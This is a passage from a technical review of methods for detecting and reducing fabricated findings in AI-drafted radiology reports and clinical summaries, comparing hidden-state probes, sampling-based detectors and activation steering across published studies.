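The fixed questions make this advantage larger. With 12 questions and eight image categories, the same short answers recur often. Suppose "colon" is the wrong answer to the location question in 90% of the training examples. A detector could then flag "colon" every time without using the image. ReXTrust could have learned this shortcut, since it read the hidden states of the answer and of the last token of the prompt. A table of error rates for each question and answer would show how well the shortcut works, but the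 benchmark does not include this baseline.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detectors on 17 text-only datasets. For Llama-3.2-3B, the average AUROC was 0.659 for white-box methods, 0.665 for methods that use token probabilities and 0.661 for methods that use only the written output. The white-box methods ranged from 0.567 (CCS) to 0.755 (MIND). As with EigenScore, access to hidden states did not by itself ensure better detection.

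The best white-box methods in *OpenHalDet* were all trained, but not all of them needed human labels. MIND, for example, uses unsupervised training. On RAGTruth, the best white-box method beat the best alternative by seven to nine points on each of the four main models. That is less than half the average lead in the endoscopy benchmark.

Evidence from actual reports suggests a similar gap. Hardy and colleagues found that ReXTrust led RadFlag by 7.5 points on chest X-ray drafts. It did better in all five categories of findings they tested, with the smallest margin on pleural findings. Labels probably explain part of this lead too.

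RadFlag's own results vary so much that a single comparison cannot establish how good it is:

| Study | Material | RadFlag's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Hardy and colleagues | MIMIC-CXR reports, one model | 0.80 |
| Zou and colleagues | MIMIC-CXR reports, four models | 0.59–0.70 |
| Zhou and colleagues | MIMIC-CXR reports, four models | 0.53–0.57 |
| Lawal and colleagues | Endoscopy answers, five models | 0.37–0.55 |

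The CLEAR and CoEV studies come from overlapping teams and both tested LLaVA-Med on MIMIC-CXR, but RadFlag scored 0.70 in the CLEAR study and 0.53 in the CoEV study. One likely reason is that the studies labeled findings differently. The CoEV study used GREEN, while the CLEAR study kept only labels that two language models agreed on, which probably removed many of the hard cases.

The ranking of the competing methods also differs between studies. Maximum token entropy beat semantic entropy on every model in the endoscopy benchmark, but in the CLEAR study semantic entropy beat it on MIMIC-CXR for all four models, by 4 to 8 points. Sampling-based methods seem to work better on reports than on three-word answers, so the benchmark's poor results for RadFlag and semantic entropy should not count heavily against using them on radiology drafts.

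A fairer test would give the rivals labels as well, for example by training a classifier on RadFlag's support counts.

### Cost and access

| Method | Extra work for each draft | Access needed | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReXTrust | Saving the hidden states, or one more pass through the model | Weights | A training set for each drafting model |
| Token entropy | Almost none | Token probabilities | None to rank statements |
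| RadFlag | Ten more drafts and a GPT-4 comparison for each sentence | Temperature setting | 300 reports to set the cutoff |
| Semantic entropy | Ten more answers and a model to group them | Repeated sampling, sometimes token probabilities | None to rank statements |
| Consistency scoring | Ten more drafts and GREEN or RadGraph | Repeated sampling | None to rank statements |
| CLEAR | A region search and a new draft for each statement | Ability to submit edited images | Unclear |

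For a draft with ten statements, RadFlag needs ten more drafts, as it would for a report of any length, plus ten calls to GPT-4. CLEAR also needs ten more drafts, and would need more for a longer report. ReXTrust can score all ten statements from hidden states the model has already computed, if the developer saves them. Li and colleagues likewise found that methods based on repeated sampling consistently took more computation, while the benefit depended on the task. Fewer than ten samples may be enough, since Wang and colleagues found that their results levelled off at about seven.

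The probe's main burden is labelling drafts from each version of the model beforehand. RadFlag needs much less labelling, with 300 reports, and token entropy can start ranking statements without any labels.

Zou and colleagues describe CLEAR's final classifier as learned, but the main text does not specify which labels they used to train it. If they used hallucination labels, CLEAR had the same kind of advantage over the methods it was compared with as ReXTrust did.

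For a vendor with the model's weights and labelled reports, a probe is the best first choice on current evidence. Token entropy is a sensible fallback for a new model without labels, and sampling is worth the extra time if the drafts are full reports. A hospital with a closed product could use RadFlag without the weights, but it would need control over the temperature, and a finished product may return the same draft every time. If RadFlag can't be used, the hospital could probe an open model instead, though this is untested.

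### Combining detectors

A developer with full access can use both kinds of method. When Hardy and colleagues combined ReXTrust with RadFlag, the AUROC rose only from 0.875 to 0.882 and the AUPRC from 0.831 to 0.847. The confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers do not explain how they chose the weights for the two scores. Generating ten extra drafts per report is a lot of extra computation for such a small gain.

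The combination may help more with devices than with pneumothorax. ReXTrust did poorly on statements about tubes, but 86% of RadFlag's flags on devices were correct, so a developer could request extra drafts only when a report mentions a device. ReXTrust, RadFlag and consistency scoring all have trouble with pneumothorax or with the pleura in general.

Adding token probabilities takes little extra computation because the model already calculates them as it generates text. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, adding two scores based on these probabilities to a combination of white-box methods raised the AUPRC by a relative 7.6% on captions of everyday photographs. A developer could add them to a probe for radiology drafts without generating any more text.

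## Reports written from records and conversations

AI models also draft clinical documents from text. A visit note summarizes a conversation between a clinician and a patient, a discharge summary describes a hospital stay, and a record summary condenses a patient's earlier notes. The source is a transcript or a medical record, so a reader can check each statement against text instead of interpreting an image. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) gives the example of a summary that says "leg ultrasound negative" when the source mentions no such scan.

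A detector for these documents has to check whether a statement follows from the supplied text, even if the statement is true of the patient. If a patient has no chest pain but the doctor never asks about it, "denies chest pain" is a fabricated finding because the patient didn't say it. The usual labelling rules for X-ray reports accept most denials that the reference report doesn't contradict, so a detector trained on those labels could miss this fabrication.

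Matching a note's words to the transcript is not enough to detect fabricated findings. A note may correctly say "afebrile" where the transcript has "your temperature is normal", or it may wrongly record that the patient "had a stroke" by copying those words from a remark about the patient's mother. Most language models can read a transcript but few can interpret an X-ray well, so running the detector on a different model from the one that wrote the draft is more practical for these notes than for X-ray reports.

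### Error rates in notes and summaries

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. The researchers, all employees of the company Tortus AI, ran 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, each on 25 transcripts. Two doctors checked every sentence against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

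Of 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained hallucinations, and 84 of those were major. The researchers sorted them into four types (the examples here are invented):

| Type | Example | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication: the transcript has no evidence for it | A follow-up appointment that nobody arranged | 82 |
| Negation: the note denies a relevant fact | "No allergies" after the patient mentions one | 56 |
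| Contextual: the note mixes unrelated topics | "Ibuprofen for asthma" when it was for a sprained ankle | 33 |
| Causality: the note speculates about a cause | "Headache due to stress" when nobody suggested this | 20 |

The 1.47% hallucination rate is an average over very different setups. In one experiment, GPT-4 extracted a list of facts before writing each note, and those 25 notes contained 54 of the 191 hallucinations. With one of the best prompts, 25 notes contained only one major hallucination. The total of 450 notes also seems to include 25 that clinicians wrote for comparison. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

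*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports that 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 real emergency visits contained at least one hallucination. This is almost 30 times the rate Asgari and colleagues found, mostly because they measured the share of sentences that were hallucinated. Their notes averaged 29 sentences, of which 0.42 were hallucinated. If every hallucination had been in a different note, 42% of their notes would have contained one, but the true share was lower because some notes had several. The errors in the emergency summaries had little potential for harm, with an average score of 0.57 out of 7.

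Reported fabrication rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of this kind. Counting individual facts instead of sentences does not make the rates comparable. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) cites evidence that the number of facts per sentence can differ by a factor of 2.6 depending on which language model splits the text.

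### A summary tool inside hospital records

In a medRxiv preprint from August 2026, Bodanki and colleagues evaluated IP Insights, a summary tool built into Epic's records software. The study covered 706 summaries from a health system with seven hospitals, according to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026). An automated detector split the summaries into "atomic content units", or single facts that can be checked. The researchers developed the detector on 30 summaries and validated it on five more, where it agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 units. On the remaining 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units as hallucinated.

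Yesil Science concludes that nearly one in eight facts was fabricated, but the validation is too small to support such a precise figure. The detector and physicians agreed on 96.95% of units, which leaves nine disagreements. If the detector was wrong equally often on the other summaries, the true rate could be from about 9% (if every mistake was a false alarm) to 15% (if every mistake was a miss). High agreement is also easier to reach when most units are supported. At a hallucination rate of 12%, a detector that never flagged anything would agree with physicians 88% of the time.

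The tool used an average of only 5.8% of the patient's available notes, so the choice of source text matters. If a report includes a fact that is missing from those notes but present elsewhere in the record, a detector that reads only the tool's input would flag it, while one that searches the whole record would not. The researchers don't specify in the published account which text they treated as the source.

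When the tool summarized the same patient twice, only 37.9% of 385 pairs of summaries had the same meaning. This is a problem for detectors such as RadFlag, which treat disagreement between drafts as a warning sign. Two summaries of a long record can differ because they select different true facts, and these detectors would flag many of those facts even though the record supports them.

### Observer probes

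An observer probe uses the hidden states of a second model, the observer, which processes the source and the finished draft.

O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, used Google's Gemma-2 models as observers. They gave the observer a passage followed by a continuation and took the hidden state at the final full stop, when the observer had processed both texts. A linear probe computed a hallucination score from this state, so a single direction in the hidden states separates supported from unsupported text.

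On summaries of news articles, the probe reached F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.99. These scores probably overstate how well it would detect real errors. GPT-4.1 wrote the false sentences when instructed to add a made-up detail, and the true ones under a different instruction. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that the probe could have learned differences in style between the two.

The second test is closer to a common danger in clinical notes. Each story begins with a fact, such as Jack having been bald for ten years, and ends several sentences later with a line that either fits or contradicts it. In the contradictory version, Jack goes to the barber for a haircut. A clinical equivalent would be a record that lists a penicillin allergy at the start and amoxicillin in the treatment plan. No single word in the ending is suspicious, so the detector has to relate the ending to the earlier fact.

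The probe had an F1 of 0.75 in the main comparison and 0.84 with the largest observer (27 billion parameters). Word overlap scored 0.66, a check for new names 0.55, and an attention-based method called Lookback Lens 0.48. If half the endings are contradictory, as the paired design suggests, flagging every ending would score 0.67. The other methods would then be no better than flagging everything, and the probe's 0.75 would be only a modest improvement.

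Training the observer further on 1,000 correct endings raised the F1 of the nine-billion-parameter model from 0.75 to 0.89. A hospital could try the same with notes that clinicians have checked, without labelling any errors. But some of the gain may come from the observer learning how correct endings in this dataset are usually worded.

O'Neill and colleagues also ran a probe over a million passages of ordinary text. The passages with the lowest hallucination scores consistently contained repetition. This makes sense for a probe trained on summaries, since text that repeats its source is usually supported. But clinicians often copy text from one day's note to the next, and an outdated examination finding could get a low score just because it appears several times.

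*Grounding Probes* provides stronger evidence because people labelled errors that models had made on their own. One probe worked on text from six different models, and leaving a model's text out of the training data lowered AUROC by only about 0.02. The researchers also asked each observer model whether any part of the text was unsupported. The answers gave AUROCs of 0.42 to 0.73, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 for probes on the same observers. Wang and Lai found the opposite for objects in photographs, where asking the model worked better than probing it.

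Several details make these probes harder to use on clinical documents:

- Summarization was the hardest of the three tasks for every observer, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.84.
- The probe scores a whole response, so a high score would not show a clinician which sentence to check. Averaging its score with that of LettuceDetect, a classifier that marks unsupported words, raised the AUROC from 0.864 for LettuceDetect alone to 0.924.
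- On text from the two models that hallucinated in only about 10% of responses, the F1 at the default cutoff fell to about 0.40.
- The observer's input stops at 4,096 tokens, and the program cuts longer inputs from the end, where the response is. With a long hospital record, it would cut off the summary that the probe is supposed to score.

*Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) found that probes on general text performed about as well as methods that need many samples, with up to 100 times less computation. The probes also worked on one model's text when they used hidden states from a smaller open model.

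### Token-level entity probes

A clinician reviewing a two-page discharge summary needs to know which drug, dose or date is suspect. The probes in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* score every token as the model generates it, so they can highlight a single name or number.

To get labels, the researchers had language models write long answers full of specific details. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities (names, dates, citations and similar items), searched the web for evidence, and marked each one as supported, unsupported or impossible to settle. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated. A person who repeated the search for 50 entities agreed with 84% of the labels. In a separate test with deliberately inserted errors, the labelling system found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

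An entity often has several tokens, and only one may be wrong. In "apixaban 5 mg", the drug may be right and the dose wrong. Training every token toward the label "hallucinated" would teach the probe to flag the drug too, so the researchers combined two losses:

loss = (1 − ω) × (loss on all tokens) + ω × (loss on the highest-scoring token of each entity)

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. At first the probe learns from every token, which gives it plenty of examples. Later it learns from the highest token score in each entity, so one high-scoring token is enough in a hallucinated entity, but every token in a supported entity must score low. If the three parts of "apixaban 5 mg" score 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, the entity's score is 0.9.

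The researchers also trained a version with LoRA, which adds small trainable adjustments to the model's own layers. This improves detection but can change what the model writes, unless training also penalizes such changes. The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B on HealthBench, a set of health questions not in the training data. The recall figures use a cutoff that wrongly flags 10% of supported entities.

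| Detector | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.604 | 26% |
| Token entropy | 0.647 | 24% |
| Linear probe | 0.873 | 65% |
| LoRA probe | 0.906 | 71% |

How useful this would be depends heavily on how often the drafting model fabricates. Suppose the LoRA probe performed equally well on the statements in clinical notes. At Asgari and colleagues' rate of 1.47%, it would produce about 10 correct flags and 99 false alarms per 1,000 statements. At the 11.79% from the Epic study, it would produce about 84 correct flags and 88 false alarms.

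Getting labels is a bigger obstacle than the error rate. A web search can check the general medical claims in HealthBench answers, but not the facts about one patient in a discharge summary. If a summary lists 5 mg of apixaban for a patient who takes 2.5 mg, a search would not reveal the error, because 5 mg is a normal dose. The researchers state that their method does not explicitly target text that contradicts a supplied source. The same training procedure could work on clinical notes, but the labels would have to come from the patient's record.

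### Work on clinical text

The observer and entity probes described above have no published results on real clinical notes. O'Neill and colleagues mention medical datasets among their limitations, and their appendix describes features for comparing notes with transcripts, but they report results only for news and invented stories.

*From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) tests a different internal signal on clinical summaries. The method uses the drafting model's attention to the source to calculate a "groundedness" score for each part of a summary, without training. It worked better with HuatuoGPT, a medical model, than with the general-purpose Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-8B, only the version that used the highest attention value did meaningfully better than guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 supplied the labels.

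*Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) trains linear probes to distinguish correct from hallucinated output in medical language models, using the layer where detection works best in each model.

Better labels exist for discharge summaries. *Reverse Probing* (2026) develops a supervised detector for single tokens in clinical text, using 100 summaries written by doctors and 100 written by language models. Two medical experts compared each summary with an account of the hospital stay and marked every unsupported fact. Unsupported passages made up 7.33% of the tokens in the doctors' summaries and 2.05% in the models'.

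This doesn't necessarily mean that doctors invent more, because a doctor who treated the patient may know things that the written account leaves out, while a model has only the text. An unsupported statement is therefore more likely to be true if it comes from a doctor than from a model. A probe trained on the doctors' summaries could learn to recognize this outside knowledge instead of fabrication, so developers should train and test on the models' summaries. These average 1.14 unsupported passages each, or about 114 in total, which is very few for training a probe.

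Automatic labels could provide more examples. *CuraView* (2026) used a language model to check 154 sentences in discharge summaries written by Meditron-7B, an open medical model. The language model flagged 45 sentences (29%), but no physician confirmed these flags.

Clinicians' edits are an unreliable source of labels. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot covering 100 hospital admissions, in which residents changed a smaller share of AI-written summaries than of physician-written ones. Attending physicians then found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts, so many sentences that the residents left alone must have been wrong.

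Any test on clinical notes should also include a strong detector that doesn't use hidden states. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined the information available from a model's output into one baseline. Adding hidden states raised the AUROC on general tasks by about 0.004 for open-ended answers and 0.039 for multiple-choice questions. The gain could be larger for notes, where the detector has to compare a statement with a long source. But a text classifier that reads the source and the draft can make that comparison too, and it would work with any drafting product.

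## Steering activations to prevent fabricated findings

Flagging a fabricated finding leaves it in the draft for a clinician to remove. Steering is meant to stop the model from writing the finding at all, by changing its hidden states while it generates the report. This needs no retraining and little extra computation. But in the most detailed test on chest X-rays, steering made the drafts more complete and also increased the number of false findings.

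### Two ways to change a hidden state

The simplest method adds a fixed multiple of a feature's direction:

*h*′ = *h* + α*d*

Steering adds α*d* to the hidden state *h*, where *d* is the feature's direction and α is the strength, which is negative to weaken the concept. This addition is the same whether or not the feature was active, so it can introduce a concept that has no basis in the image.

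The second method edits the features that are already active. The SAE turns the hidden state into a list of feature strengths *z*, and the developer changes some of them to get *z*′. The developer could then replace part of the hidden state with the edited reconstruction:

*h*′ = (1 − α)*h* + α × decode(*z*′)

An SAE never rebuilds a hidden state perfectly, so this adds errors even if the developer edits nothing. The alternative is to add only the difference that the edit makes:

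*h*′ = *h* + α × (decode(*z*′) − decode(*z*))

Suppose an SAE reconstructs the hidden state (3, 1) as (3, 0), using only a feature with direction (1, 0), and we set that feature to zero with α = 0.2. The first formula gives 0.8 × (3, 1) + 0.2 × (0, 0) = (2.4, 0.8). The second gives (3, 1) + 0.2 × (−3, 0) = (2.4, 1). Both weaken the feature by a fifth, but only the second leaves the second coordinate unchanged. The second formula also has no direct effect when a developer tries to amplify an inactive feature, because doubling an activation of zero still gives zero.

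### Adding single features to MAIRA-2

Bouzid and colleagues used the first method on MAIRA-2, with strengths of 10 and −10 at every token of the prompt and the report. They wanted a best case, so they chose 67 features with mostly reliable names, including some chosen for being often active. GPT-4o then compared the steered and original reports for 7,906 studies. It scored changes to the named concept (on-target) and all other changes (off-target).

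No feature produced purely on-target changes in more than 11.3% of reports. Nothing changed in about 35% of cases across all features. The pleural effusion feature changed both its own concept and something else in 27.4% of reports. The features for rib fractures, scoliosis and telephone calls produced off-target changes in more than half of the reports and on-target changes in almost none.

The telephone feature is a natural target for steering, since MAIRA-2 has no information about whether anyone made a call. In one example, the original draft described a small right effusion with a drainage catheter and no pneumothorax. Strengthening the feature added a small pneumothorax at the top of the right lung, a left effusion and "tips in the esophagus", but no mention of a telephone call. Radiologists phone colleagues about urgent findings such as a pneumothorax, so the feature may also represent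 findings that usually prompt a call.

A change that GPT-4o scored as purely on-target can still be a clinical error, because GPT-4o compared two texts and did not check the X-ray. The feature with the 11.3% result represents clear lungs. In one report, strengthening it replaced "a new opacity in the right mid lung, which is concerning for pneumonia" with "the lungs are clear", and GPT-4o gave this change a perfect score. GPT-4o also gave full on-target marks when steering the effusion feature changed "no pleural effusion" to a small left effusion.

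Subtracting a feature is closer to what a developer would want than adding one. Features that worked well when added usually worked well when subtracted, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But subtraction had side effects too. In one report, subtracting an atelectasis feature removed the mention of atelectasis and also replaced an improving right effusion with "there is no pleural effusion".

Some of the off-target changes are less serious than they look, because a more descriptive steered report counts as very different from an original that says only "no significant interval change". The steering strength may also have been too high. Hidden states at this layer had an average length of about 22, so a strength of 10 is large if each direction has the usual length of 1. Bouzid and colleagues also found that they had trained the SAE with its nested groups in reverse order. They think this made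 the features slightly harder to interpret but do not expect it to change the steering results much.

### Choosing features by their effect on errors

The telephone example shows the risk of choosing features by name. In a University of Zurich study from May 2026, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues instead chose features by measuring their effect on a report's errors. They trained separate SAEs for RadVLM, LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne.

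They first tried ranking features by how strongly each one correlated with the number of errors GREEN found in a report. This is cheap, but a feature can accompany errors without causing them. For the main results they used a causal screen instead:

1. Keep about 500 features per layer whose average strength differs most between the reports with the most errors and those with the fewest.
2. Set one feature to zero, have the model rewrite 100 reports, and recount false findings, missing findings, wrong locations and wrong severities.
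3. If an error type becomes less common, treat the feature as harmful for that type. If it becomes more common, treat the feature as helpful.

For example, switching off one feature at layer 16 increased missing findings by 0.37 per report across the 100 reports, so the researchers classed it as helpful. This feature is most active on phrases such as "multiple old bilateral rib fractures". Switching off another feature, which responds to descriptions of devices, reduced false findings by 0.16 per report, so they classed it as harmful.

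During generation, the system sets the harmful features to zero and doubles the helpful ones at layers 8, 16, 20 and 24, then adds the difference, scaled by α, to the hidden state. The researchers chose α on validation reports, settling on 0.2 for RadVLM and 0.5 for the other two models. At 0.2, a harmful feature loses only a fifth of its contribution and a helpful one gains only a fifth. Replacing the hidden state with the edited reconstruction worked much worse, and quality dropped sharply once α reached 0.25.

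Preparing RadVLM took about 27 GPU-hours, compared with about 350 for reinforcement learning on the same model. Steering added less than 5% to the time needed to generate a report. The table shows the main results on MIMIC-CXR, with scores from 0 to 100:

| Model | GREEN | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 | Reported composite gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadVLM | 27.7 → 28.8 | 18.6 → 21.0 | 47.7 → 50.3 | 5.4% |
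| LLaVA-Rad | 28.5 → 31.4 | 16.8 → 19.4 | 53.3 → 52.6 | 7.2% |
| CheXOne | 22.3 → 24.9 | 18.9 → 20.2 | 35.5 → 38.7 | 17.0% |

The composite score is 40% GREEN, 30% RadGraph, 20% CheXbert and 10% BERTScore, a measure of text similarity. CheXOne's composite can't have risen by the reported 17.0%, because none of the four parts rose by more than 11.7%. The published parts give a composite of 26.6 before steering and 29.2 after, a gain of 9.7%. That is still the largest gain of the three models, even though CheXOne's developers had already trained it with reinforcement learning.

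### More findings, including more false ones

The composite score does not show which errors changed. For RadVLM, the researchers also published GREEN's count of clinically significant errors across 3,314 test reports:

| Error | Before steering | After steering | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False finding | 5,305 | 6,417 | +1,112 |
| Missing finding | 7,888 | 7,234 | −654 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 | 1,208 | +168 |
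| Wrong severity | 881 | 953 | +72 |
| False comparison | 194 | 136 | −58 |
| Missing comparison | 71 | 66 | −5 |
| Total | 15,379 | 16,014 | +635 |

Steering raised the average number of false findings per report from 1.6 to 1.9, adding 1.7 false findings for every missing finding it recovered. The GREEN score still rose because a recovered finding raises it more than a false finding lowers it.

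Nooralahzadeh and colleagues argue that the steered model writes more complete reports, with some repeated template text. They also argue that the extra errors are not evidence of dangerous fabrication. They point out that RadGraph and CheXbert scores also rose, which would be unlikely if the model were adding diseases at random, and that many helpful features respond to habits of careful reporting, such as working through the lungs, heart and bones in order.

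Repetition can explain very little of the increase. The feature the researchers link to repeated phrases was clearly active in only 43 of 9,951 reports. At that rate, it would be clearly active in about 14 of the 3,314 test reports, far too few to account for 1,112 false findings.

Template text is a more plausible explanation, but the table counts only errors that GREEN classified as clinically significant, which should exclude harmless sentences about normal anatomy. GREEN is unreliable on false findings, so some of the 1,112 may still be harmless. Others are probably fabricated. In one published example, the unsteered draft correctly described a slightly large heart, and the steered draft added a mild compression deformity of a vertebra. In another, steering produced a pleural effusion and atelectasis in the report of a normal study. A radiologist would have to read a sample of the added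 findings to estimate how many are like these.

The way the researchers combined their feature lists probably contributed to the increase. They pooled the harmful features for all four error types, and treated a feature as harmful if it was harmful for one type, even if it was helpful for another. This rule put one layer 20 feature on the list to suppress, although switching it off increased false findings by 0.33 per report while reducing missing findings by 0.14.

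A developer who cared mainly about fabrication could suppress only the features that increase false findings, but this would probably increase missing findings. At layer 16, switching off any one of 100 features reduced false findings, and for 80 of them it also increased missing findings. The developer would also need to choose α by counting false findings, whereas the Zurich team chose it using overall report scores.

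### A second collection of X-rays

The researchers then applied the same RadVLM settings to 3,307 IU-Xray studies without adjusting anything. Missing findings fell by 850, but false findings rose by 223, from 2,140 to 2,363. Total errors fell by 713, and GREEN rose from 49.7 to 53.6.

The trade-off was much better here, with about one new false finding for every four missing findings recovered. But false findings still rose by 10%, and CheXbert F1 fell from 49.2 to 47.0. Some reports clearly improved. In one, steering removed a false statement that the heart was enlarged. In another, it added a mention of a dialysis catheter missing from the original draft.

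The difference between the two datasets makes it hard to predict what would happen at a new hospital. IU-Xray's drafts had far fewer false findings to begin with, and its reports are shorter.

### Which features different models share

Features in different models have no common numbering, so Nooralahzadeh and colleagues compared their effects. For each model, they took the top 100 helpful and top 100 harmful features per layer and worked out which type of error each one mainly affected. They then measured how similar the mix of error types was between models, where 1 means identical:

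| Models | Helpful features (95% interval) | Harmful features (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| RadVLM and LLaVA-Rad | 0.65 (0.60–0.75) | 0.42 (0.33–0.50) |
| RadVLM and CheXOne | 0.75 (0.56–0.94) | 0.58 (0.45–0.71) |
| LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne | 0.75 (0.65–0.80) | 0.41 (0.25–0.62) |

A second measure compared the average effect on each error type. It was 0.91 to 0.95 for helpful features but as low as 0.25 for harmful ones.

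Their explanation is that every chest X-ray model learns the same good reporting patterns, such as stating explicitly that a finding is absent and listing old fractures, while the bad patterns depend more on how each model was trained. RadVLM, for instance, tends to end reports with "No pleural effusions. No pulmonary edema. No pneumonia." regardless of what the image shows.

This is plausible, but the numbers show only that the features affect a similar mix of errors, not that the models share features. The similarity could also come from how the models react to disturbance in general. At layer 24 of RadVLM, 494 of the 500 candidates increased false findings when switched off. It is more likely that almost any disturbance at that layer produced extra false findings in those 100 reports than that nearly every candidate prevents fabrication. If the other models react in the same way, their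 "helpful" features will look alike whatever they represent.

One supposedly helpful feature was clearly active in only 290 of 9,951 reports, so we would expect it to be clearly active in about three of the 100 reports in the screen. Yet switching it off added 27 false findings. Weaker activity in other reports may explain some of this, but chance probably played a part too. Repeating the screen with randomly chosen features and a fresh set of reports would help show how much of the effect was chance.

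The harmful features matter most to anyone reusing a detector, and they are the ones that differ between models, so a developer would have to find them again for each drafting model. They may be poor detectors even in the original model. The feature for RadVLM's closing list has 98% of its activity in the second half of the report, so a detector that used it would partly detect position. The harmful device feature is active in 29% of reports, and many of those patients presumably have real devices.

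### Removing comparisons with earlier exams

Steering might be easier with a narrower target. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*, tried to remove references to earlier exams from the impression section. They collected pairs of reports on the same X-ray, one with comparisons and one without, and used the differences between the reports' hidden states to find a direction to subtract.

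Subtracting the obvious direction from the activations of BiomedGPT barely reduced a classifier's score for comparison language (0.237 to 0.235), while clinical F1 fell from 0.224 to 0.172. The direction apparently represented disease as well as comparison language, since words like "worsening" tend to accompany real findings.

Li and colleagues then had a language model sort the findings into groups such as "improved", "worsened" and "unchanged". They calculated one direction per group, made these directions perpendicular to each other and averaged them. This was meant to cancel the clinical content, which differs between groups, and keep the comparison style the groups share. It is not obvious why this should work, because making the directions perpendicular removes much of what they have in common.

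The new direction did better, lowering the classifier's score to 0.189, reducing sentences with comparison language from 0.22 to 0.16 per report, and raising clinical F1 to 0.321. But the rise in F1 may have little to do with the drop in comparison language, because another version of the method raised F1 to 0.295 without changing either of the main measures of comparison language.

The published examples also show that steering can remove more than the comparison. One original draft described a moderate to large left effusion, severe cardiomegaly and pacemaker leads, but the steered version was "mild pulmonary edema with bilateral pleural effusions".

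Steering had no effect on LLaVA-Med. Li and colleagues suggest that its architecture is harder to steer because it feeds image information into the decoder only at the start. A simpler explanation is that LLaVA-Med's drafts contained no comparison words before steering, so steering had nothing to remove.

### Comparing with random directions

Steering can also appear to improve diagnosis when it only makes the model answer yes more often. Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models*, tested this by asking three models whether 624 children's chest X-rays showed pneumonia. They built one steering direction from sentences about pneumonia, one from X-rays with and without pneumonia, and one from general yes and no answers.

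With a fixed cutoff of 0.5, the pneumonia sentences raised MedGemma-4B's F1 from 0.576 to 0.868. The direction for yes and no answers, which contains nothing about pneumonia, raised it to 0.873. Farina and colleagues then chose a suitable cutoff for each version of each model on separate images:

| Model | No steering | Pneumonia sentences | Pneumonia X-rays | Yes and no answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
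| MedGemma-4B | 0.891 | 0.885 | 0.899 | 0.887 |
| NV-Reason-CXR-3B | 0.769 | 0.862 | 0.873 | 0.798 |
| CheXOne-3B | 0.853 | 0.867 | 0.852 | 0.807 |

Nearly all of MedGemma's improvement disappeared. Changing the cutoff, which requires no access to hidden states, worked as well as steering.

Only NV-Reason clearly improved. Before steering, its F1 was 0.769, the same score it would get by reporting pneumonia in every X-ray, since 390 of the 624 showed it. Even after steering, it wrongly reported pneumonia in about 40% of the normal X-rays.

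The researchers also tried 20 random directions for each comparison. For CheXOne, the random directions changed the fixed-cutoff score about as much as the chosen ones did. CheXOne also had the largest gain in the Zurich study, where random features would be a useful control too.

### Why a good probe may be a poor guide for steering

Subtracting an accurate probe's direction from a model's activations may not prevent fabrication. A probe can use any pattern that accompanies an error, including one that has no effect on what the model writes next. Changing that pattern would lower the probe's score without correcting the report.

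*Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested steering on seven general language models, shifting each model's activations along its probe's direction at six strengths. None of the 42 combinations corrected a single hallucinated answer. However, each edit changed only one position in one layer, so a broader edit might do better.

O'Neill and colleagues changed how often a small Gemma model hallucinated in news summaries. The hallucination rate was 86% when they pushed the model strongly toward the hallucination direction and 35% when they pushed it equally strongly away. But the push away also raised their repetition score to 0.84, compared with less than 0.05 for the push toward hallucination. Repetitive summaries have less room for invented claims, so the lower rate does not necessarily mean the summaries were more accurate.

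The closest clinical comparison comes from Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 written patient cases, and it missed 79 of the 144 that needed urgent attention. A probe on the same model's hidden states separated urgent from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers then tried to correct the answers:

| Method | Missed cases corrected (of 79) | Correct detections lost (of 65) |
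|---|---|---|
| Setting 20 SAE features to typical values for detected cases | 0 | 0 |
| Replacing part of the hidden state at one layer | 6 | 6 |
| Adding a direction toward correct detections, low strength | 5 | 5 |
| Adding the same direction, high strength | 19 | 4 |

Even with the best method, the model missed 64 of the 144 urgent cases, including 4 it had detected before. Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has nearly perfect knowledge it fails to use, but their probe result probably overstates this. Physicians wrote half of the cases, including 132 of the urgent ones, while the other half were real patient messages and mostly harmless. A detector that only recognized which cases physicians wrote would reach an AUROC of 0.83.

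The SAE result is also weak evidence about SAE steering in general. About 1,455 features were active on each token, so changing 20 of them may have been too small an edit to have an effect. Changing random features had no effect either.

### Steering only when a detector gives a warning

Constant steering also changes statements that were already correct. A system could reduce this damage by steering only when a probe flags a possible error. Two studies of medical language models reached different conclusions about whether this helps.

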